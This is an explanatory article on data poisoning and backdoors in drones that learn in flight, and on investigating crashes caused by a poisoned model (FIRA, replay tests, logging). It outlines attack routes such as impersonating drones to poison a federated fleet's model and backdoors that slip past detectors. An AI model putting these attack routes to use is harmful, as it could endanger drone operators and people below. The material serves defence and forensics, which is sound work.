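Robust aggregation works only if enough honest updates arrive. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attacker who forces a drone off the wireless network and then takes its place with extracted credentials. Systems that authenticated drones by a single factor did not detect the impostor. Someone who captures a drone and reads its credentials may therefore be able to poison the whole fleet's shared model. Forcing honest drones offline also increases the share of malicious updates. If an attacker with two compromised drones in a fleet of ten forced six honest ones offline, half of the remaining updates would be malicious. The aggregator should therefore postpone a round when too many drones are missing.

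Some swarms have no central aggregator. *TASER* (2026) studies a design in which each drone exchanges updates only with its immediate neighbours, and limited bandwidth discourages sending full updates. A drone with three neighbours would combine four updates including its own, so two compromised neighbours would supply half of them. No drone receives enough of the swarm's updates to detect that the same odd update is reaching drones throughout the swarm.

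### What PADEX could diagnose

Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms*, tried to recognise a poisoned swarm model from how it uses its inputs. They tested their framework, PADEX, only in simulation, on drones that form teams to observe points of interest. They calculated good teams for 10,000 random starting positions and trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the teams from the drones' coordinates. They then added false positions and poor team choices to the training data, raising the poisoned share from 10% to 40% in steps of five percentage points. Accuracy fell from 91% to 63%.

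To compare the clean and poisoned models, they used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. If a model usually gives a drone a 50% chance of joining a team but gives it 80% in one case, SHAP might attribute +40 points to its east–west position and −10 to its north–south position. The researchers compared the average effects of the inputs over 100 samples:

| Share of poisoned data | p-value for the difference from the clean model | Significant at 5%? |
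|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.26 | No |
| 30% | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 40% | 0.0007 | Yes |

Asadi and colleagues write that inefficient cooperation can be identified when poisoning exceeds 10%, but their statistical test did not detect a difference at 20%. By the time the test did detect one, the training data was so corrupted that an ordinary accuracy check might have been enough to reveal the problem.

The method requires a model known to be clean. It can show that a later model uses its inputs differently, but not which drone or record caused the change. Training on legitimate data from a new area could also change the inputs' effects. The researchers leave recognising particular types of attack to future work, and they didn't test a backdoor, which might leave the average effects almost unchanged.

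### Choosing limits on learning

Each protection limits useful learning as well as poisoning, so the choice depends on how much the drone needs to adapt.

| Protection | What can get past it | Cost in adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing safety-critical layers | Poison that acts through the remaining layers, batch averages or the model's memory | The frozen layers can't adjust to new conditions |
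| Limiting the size of updates | Many small changes in the same direction | Slower learning when conditions really do change suddenly |
| Testing each update on trusted data | Errors in situations that the test set omits, including most backdoors | Rejection of useful updates that do worse on older conditions |
| Delaying updates | Poison that the review misses | No benefit from new data until the delay ends |
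| Returning to an earlier version | Poison that was already in the saved version | Loss of everything learned since |
| Using an independent safety controller | Harmful actions within the permitted limits | Learning continues, but the drone can't use everything it learns |

Freezing is safest for functions that rarely need to change, such as obstacle avoidance. The owner must also freeze the averages that the network uses, since Wu and colleagues attacked models in which most weights were already fixed. A model can still adapt with all its parameters fixed. *UAV-OVO* (2026) describes a method for recognising human actions in drone video that corrects for a new viewing angle in this way. This prevents lasting damage to the weights, but an attacker who influences the video may still influence the correction.

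Limiting the size of each change would have helped in the ten-drone example. If the aggregator capped changes at 0.2 in either direction, the compromised drone's −5 would become −0.2 and the mean would be 0.07 instead of −0.41. But if the −5 came from an honest drone over snow, that drone would need at least 25 rounds to report the full change. The owner should also limit how far the model can move in total from the tested version, because 100 changes of 0.2 can add up to 20.

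A trusted test set can fail in a similar way. If the owner accepts any update that loses no more than half a percentage point against the previous version, 20 updates can add up to a 10-point loss. Comparing each candidate with the original release prevents this decline. The test set also needs protection. When Jedrzejczak and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in their trusted data, the share of attacks they traced to the right drones fell from 100% to 83%. Cutting the clean set from 6,000 examples to 600 did not change that share.

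Delaying updates until after landing gives the owner time for such tests and prevents a poisoned update from affecting the flight that produced it. However, the drone then flies without the benefit of adaptation, which can be large. In the CIFAR10-C experiments without an attacker, adaptation reduced the error from 44% to 20%. A compromise is to let the drone adapt a temporary copy of its model in the air and delete the copy after landing unless it passes the tests, although an attacker could still affect that flight.

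Restoring an earlier version of a poisoned model works only if the owner has kept one from before the attack. A fleet that updates daily and discovers the poisoning after a month needs more than 30 saved versions, and loses a month of legitimate learning. The owner must also quarantine that month's data before retraining. Restoring a model is riskier in flight than on the ground, because the older version may be unprepared for conditions the drone has since adapted to.

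A safety controller that doesn't depend on the adapting model can prevent some accidents even when that model has been poisoned. The inspection drone's fixed safety region around the tower is an example. Ideally, the controller should have its own sensors. It can stop a drone from flying into a wall or a closed area, but it can't detect that the drone is following the wrong person at a safe distance.

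## Finding out whether a poisoned model caused a crash

After a crash, the owner needs to know whether to retrain the model, add a sensor or fix a software bug. The evidence may be gone because the aircraft burned, sank or came down in hostile territory. If the model was learning in flight, the copy on the ground is older than the one that made the last decision.

Different causes can also look alike. If a drone flies into a closed area, someone may have spoofed its satellite navigation, its navigation model may have learned to mistake one place for another, or its software may have an ordinary bug. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), which used language models to search for errors in PX4 and ArduPilot, found 105 previously unknown flaws. In one, PX4 accepts a new no-fly zone but doesn't reliably recheck a mission that the operator has already loaded. The drone can then enter the zone even though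 every sensor and model is working properly.

How much an investigator can establish depends on what they can examine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, distinguish investigators who have a model's weights and training data, those who have only logs and configuration files, and those who see only inputs and outputs. For a drone, these might be the manufacturer, the operator and an outside accident investigator. The manufacturer can look for the training records behind a bad decision, while the outside investigator can usually give only a low-confidence account of how the model behaved.

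### Replaying the recorded input

If the recorded input and the deployed model both survive the crash, a person first has to decide what the correct output was. The investigator can then run the input through the deployed model and through a trusted reference model that someone else trained on clean data.

| Deployed model | Reference model | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | The input, or a weakness that both models share |
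| Wrong | Right | The deployed model's parameters |
| Right | Right | Flight software, hardware, weather, or a gap in the recording |
| Right | Wrong | The reference, which may be too weak for this test |

The test can give the wrong answer. A failure in only the deployed model doesn't prove poisoning, because the FlyTrap tests showed that an input attack may deceive only one model, and a deployed model can handle an unusual scene worse than the reference without any attack. Poisoning can also make both models fail if they contain the same poisoned public network.

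Using more reference models helps the investigator judge whether an ordinary training error caused the mistake. If none of 20 independently trained references makes the same mistake, the investigator can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such models would. That makes an ordinary training error less likely, but a tailored input attack is still possible.

Hardware faults can also change a model's parameters. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026), a study of flight controllers, describes how disturbances to a chip's power supply can flip bits or alter stored data. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping a single bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the model doesn't learn in flight, comparing the recovered file with the signed release would reveal any change to the stored parameters. If the files match but the drone made a different decision than the signed model would have made, the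 fault may have occurred in working memory.

The replay can also be inaccurate. Replaying a policy with memory requires its internal state from before the crash as well as the last image. Sakib, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out that replaying a robot's recorded messages may not reproduce a fault, because delays and dropped messages differ from the original run. So the investigator should first check that the replay reproduces the decision in the flight log.

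If a drone learns in flight, the investigator can also compare saved versions of its model. When the first version gives the correct output, the last one doesn't, and the error persists once it appears, a binary search can find the update that introduced it. Searching 1,000 versions takes about ten replays. The data used for that update may show whether someone tampered with the scene or the drone learned from its own errors.

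#### Replaying the whole flight

Running one image through a model doesn't show whether a different decision would have prevented the crash. Choi, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *RVPLAYER*, replay whole journeys in a simulator and change one factor at a time. Their system compares the vehicle's measured motion with a prediction and attributes the difference to the environment:

$$\hat d = \dot s - \dot s_m$$

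Here $\dot s$ is the measured rate of change of the vehicle's state, such as its acceleration, and $\dot s_m$ is the predicted rate. If the motors should have produced an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared but the measured acceleration was only 1.4, the system records a disturbance of −0.6 and applies it during the replay.

In one example, an attacker changes a control setting days before a drone crashes during a sharp turn in strong wind. In simulation, removing either the changed setting or the wind prevents the crash, so the crash required both. In a comparison with other tools, the system found the cause of all 68 attacks on drones, ground robots and recorded car journeys. It also raised no false alarms on ten accidents with natural causes.

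Choi and colleagues assumed that investigators could recover the vehicle and its logs, and they did not test poisoned models. An investigator could extend their method to poisoned models by replacing the drone's model with an earlier version, but the simulator would then need to produce realistic camera images for every new position.

Tracing a crash to a software bug takes more than a standard flight log, which records the vehicle's motion but not which parts of the program ran. In *From Control Model to Program*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) added their own logging and traced ten accidents to real ArduPilot bugs. The extra logs took up 1.3 gigabytes in 30 minutes. Sending them live would need about 5.8 megabits per second, so this method also depends on recovering the aircraft.

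### FIRA: investigating without the aircraft

*FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) examines the harder case in which the drone is lost and its model was learning in flight. It assumes that an attacker poisons the model by changing what the drone's sensors pick up. It does not cover jamming, interference with the radio link or malicious software on the drone.

Before the flight, FIRA analyses the drone's firmware, without needing its source code, and builds a graph of which software modules send data to which others. It then adds the learned model. A convolutional network has too many units to track individually, so FIRA treats each output channel of a layer as one "neuron group" and measures how much each group contributes to each of the model's answers. The graph connects the camera, the model's most influential groups, the flight controllers and the motors.

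During the flight, the drone sends selected module data and model updates to the ground. It sends data more often from modules that have more connections or faster-changing data. It sends motor data, for example, only when the motors' output changes noticeably. FIRA uses the remaining bandwidth to send updates for the most influential groups of neurons, especially those in deeper layers. One layer of the network in the study has 960 groups of 1,440 weights each. Sending the whole layer once would take 44 seconds at 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), so FIRA sent between 70 and 320 groups over links of 0.1 to 1 Mb/s.

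The study's timing is hard to reconcile with these sizes. Seventy groups contain about 100,000 weights, or 3.2 megabits, which would take 32 seconds to send at 0.1 Mb/s. Huang and colleagues report an average of 1.8 seconds and don't explain the difference. If the longer figure is right, the ground copy could miss an update that the drone learned shortly before it crashed.

After the crash, FIRA looks for when the motors began to behave abnormally. It works backwards through the graph, keeping only modules that sent data in the relevant time window. If this path leads to the learned model, FIRA takes the last neuron groups it received and copies them into the old ground model. An existing backdoor detector then examines the rebuilt model.

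#### Results from 48 simulated crashes

Huang and colleagues ran four missions: following a target, avoiding obstacles, recognising a location and landing. They combined these with four firmware versions, two from PX4 and two from ArduPilot, and three link speeds, which gave 48 crashes, many of them closely related. In the simulator, the drones learned from images that they labelled with a distance sensor or with their own predictions, and the attacker placed triggers in the scenes they learned from.

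FIRA flagged the model as poisoned in 47 cases and correctly attributed the crash in 46, or 95.8%. The graph contained the complete path from sensor to motors every time.

The next table gives attack success rates for one PX4 version. A fully updated model has every weight the drone learned, while a rebuilt model has only the groups of weights that FIRA sent.

| Mission | Fully updated model | Rebuilt models |
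|---|---|---|
| Landing | 82.0% | 13.6% to 24.0% |
| Obstacle avoidance | 61.1% | 15.9% to 21.6% |
| Location | 56.3% | 13.8% to 19.4% |
| Target following | 95.9% | 11.2% to 19.4% |

The backdoors were much weaker in the rebuilt models. Most were still detectable, but a rebuilt model would often fail to reproduce the decision that caused the crash. FIRA also doesn't send camera images, so the investigator can't run the replay test. FIRA can show that the model had learned a backdoor and was issuing commands before the crash, but not that the trigger was in view at the time.

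#### Why sending more neurons made detection worse

FIRA's first miss was in a landing mission run over the slowest link used for those landings. It recognised that the model was poisoned but didn't identify which wrong answer had caused the crash. The paper gives the link speed as 0.1 Mb/s in its text but 0.3 Mb/s in its table.

The second miss was in target following, where FIRA found the backdoor with about 70 neuron groups and with about 140, but not with about 100. Huang and colleagues explain that online learning had added the backdoor while preserving most of the model's normal behaviour. The 70 most influential groups carried strong signs of poisoning, but adding the next groups, which mostly behaved normally, hid those signs from the detector.

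This can happen, for example, in a simplified detector that averages a suspicion score over all groups. If 70 groups score 0.6, adding 34 groups that score 0.1 lowers the average from 0.6 to 0.44. A threshold of 0.5 would catch the set of 70 groups but miss the set of 104.

This explanation is incomplete, though, because the fastest link also sent the same normal groups and detection still succeeded. The groups sent after them may have contained more of the backdoor, or the result may have been chance, since only one of the four firmware versions failed at this setting. An investigator could run the detector on several subsets of the received groups, but each extra test increases the risk of a false alarm.

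#### No innocent crashes, and no real hardware

All 48 crashes involved a poisoned model. A tool that attributed every crash to poisoning would have been right about the poisoning in all of them, so the 95.8% doesn't measure how often FIRA would report poisoning in a clean model. The paper's appendices include no crashes caused by wind, motor failure or software bugs, and no false-alarm rate.

Some indirect evidence comes from models rebuilt from in-flight updates, which responded to the trigger in at most 3% of tests before the poisoning and at least 11% afterwards. But an investigator who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this difference. *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) describes code that also updates a clean landing model with clean data and measures its accuracy. This would be a useful starting point for a false-alarm test, but the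 appendix gives no false-alarm rate and, according to the appendix, the files include no real accident data.

Georgia Tech's *Research Gets to the Core of AI Drone Crashes* (2026) says that FIRA distinguished cyberattacks from environmental or mechanical causes, but the 48 cases don't test this ability. A particularly useful test would be a drone whose motor fails while its model contains an inactive backdoor. The model would have been issuing commands until the crash, so FIRA might attribute the mechanical failure to the model.

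False alarms matter because poisoning is probably a rare cause of crashes. Suppose it causes one crash in 100, and a tool detects 96% of those but also flags 5% of other crashes. Poisoning would have caused only about 16% of the crashes the tool flagged.

Huang and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. Their appendix outlines a plan for real missions in which someone could collect images, fly the drone, introduce triggers and cause crashes, but it reports no flights. They tested only camera-based convolutional networks and left other designs, such as transformers, to future work. FIRA is therefore a promising way to preserve evidence, but an accident investigator shouldn't yet treat its result as proof.

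### Looking for anomalies in flight data

Many drone security systems look for unusual sensor readings or commands without examining the learned model. Tufekci and Tunc (2026), in *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones*, built a drone and recorded normal flights and four kinds of attack: satellite-navigation spoofing, altered commands, replayed commands and floods of messages. They trained a network with memory to classify sequences of 20 messages, and it was right 98.08% of the time.

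That figure is less impressive than it looks. Undertrained versions of the detector scored 80.77%, and their other published score matches what a detector would get by always naming the most common class. The final version's scores match those of a detector that missed every example of one rare class, about 2% of the test data. The study has no separate results for each attack, so we can't tell which class this might have been. Neighbouring sequences also share 15 of their 20 messages, and it's unclear from the study whether any were split between the training and test sets.

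None of the attacks involved a poisoned model. Spoofing is easier to notice in flight data than poisoning because it can make sensors disagree. For example, satellite navigation might show that a drone moved 3 metres in a second while its motion sensors show that it hovered. But if a poisoned model sends the drone towards the wrong landing pad at 3 metres per second, the satellite position, the motion sensors and the command all agree. The flight looks normal unless the detector can also compare it with the drone's intended destination.

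Careful spoofing can keep the disagreement small too, as Wang and colleagues showed in simulation, so the advantage is only relative.

*Mission (Im)Possible* provides a measured example of smooth but wrong flight, although it concerns software bugs and simulated logs. The researchers tested detectors on 25 flights with a logic flaw and 25 normal ones:

| Detector | Flawed flights found | Normal flights wrongly flagged |
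|---|---|---|
| Dronlomaly, which uses motion data | 4 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Language model without a suspected flaw | 18 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Language model with a suspected flaw | 19 of 25 | 3 of 25 |

Knowing what might have gone wrong mainly reduced false alarms. For a learned model, an investigator would similarly need to know what the drone saw and what it should have decided, which a log of speed and position can't show.

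Some logging systems save the least data when the drone flies smoothly, even if a poisoned model is making its decisions. To save space, Choi and colleagues' system records environmental disturbances more often only when the vehicle departs from its predicted motion. A drone that accurately carries out a bad decision wouldn't trigger the extra recording. Owners of such systems should also have them record whenever the learned model changes its target, chooses a landing site or updates its parameters.

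### Records to keep before a loss

An owner can't create most of this evidence after a crash. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend signed and hashed copies of weights and training data, saved versions, and a record of how each model descends from earlier ones. Adapted to a drone, the list looks like this:

| Record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the approved model and the converted file on the drone | Whether the drone flew the approved version |
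| Each in-flight update, its time and the data behind it | When the model changed, and what changed it |
| Model inputs, outputs and any internal memory | Whether a replay reproduces the decision |
| Raw sensor readings and estimated position | Whether the sensors agreed |
| Commands, their senders and changes to settings | Whether an operator, intruder or bug was involved |
| Motor output, battery state and safety interventions | Whether the aircraft could carry out the decision |

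These records need a common clock. If the camera's clock is half a second behind the flight controller's, a drone flying at 20 metres per second will appear to have been 10 metres from its true position when the camera recorded an object.

The slowest link in the FIRA study couldn't carry even one 20-kilobyte image per second, which needs 0.16 Mb/s. Compression can also remove the details that misled the model, so the drone should keep the original images in crash-resistant storage and send only small copies. A 32-byte hash of the model, taken after every update, proves which version was running, but nobody can rebuild the weights from it.

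Limiting how many parameters the drone can change makes the record of its updates smaller. Eschmann and colleagues' 2,084-parameter policy would take about 0.7 seconds to send in full at 0.1 Mb/s. If an owner let only a few thousand parameters of a larger model change, the drone could send every update in full, giving the investigator an exact copy instead of FIRA's partial one.

Owners should test the logging under load. Choi and colleagues found that a real drone flight lost 85.6% of its log events when two detailed logging options were on, because the processor was too slow. The logs also need protection from tampering. *Built To Fall*, a 2026 DFRWS workshop on digital forensics, covers how weaknesses in MAVLink can hinder an investigation as well as endanger the drone. Signing each log entry together with the hash of the previous one would reveal later changes and deletions, if an attacker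 can't use the signing key.

If the owner recovers the drone with its power still on, investigators should copy the working memory first, because the latest weights may disappear when the power goes off. If the model is encrypted and the drone erases its key after a crash, investigators can't read the model unless the owner has kept a copy of the key on the ground.

*Organizational and Socio-Technical Challenges in UAV Incidents* (2026) notes that most drone forensics research took place in controlled settings and that little of it examined how practitioners investigate real incidents. Owners can find some of the gaps in their records by staging a harmless failure and asking someone who wasn't involved to explain it from the logs.

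#### Why extraction leaves little trace

Even complete records may not show that someone copied the model. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) classifies this kind of copying as an attack that only queries a model, so the model's hash doesn't change.

The attacker in the study by Choi and colleagues may buy a copy of the vehicle or work out its control settings by watching it fly, and neither would appear in the victim's logs. Any record of queries to a captured drone stays on a computer the owner no longer has.

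The owner may still find indirect signs that someone copied the model, such as a missing aircraft, an unexplained download of flight logs, or an object that repeatedly approached the drone to provoke a reaction. An input attack that works only on the owner's model might also suggest that the attacker had a copy, although the attacker could have found it by trial and error on a purchased drone. Access records for the servers that store models and logs are worth keeping longer than the flight data, because the owner may not discover a copy until months after it was made.
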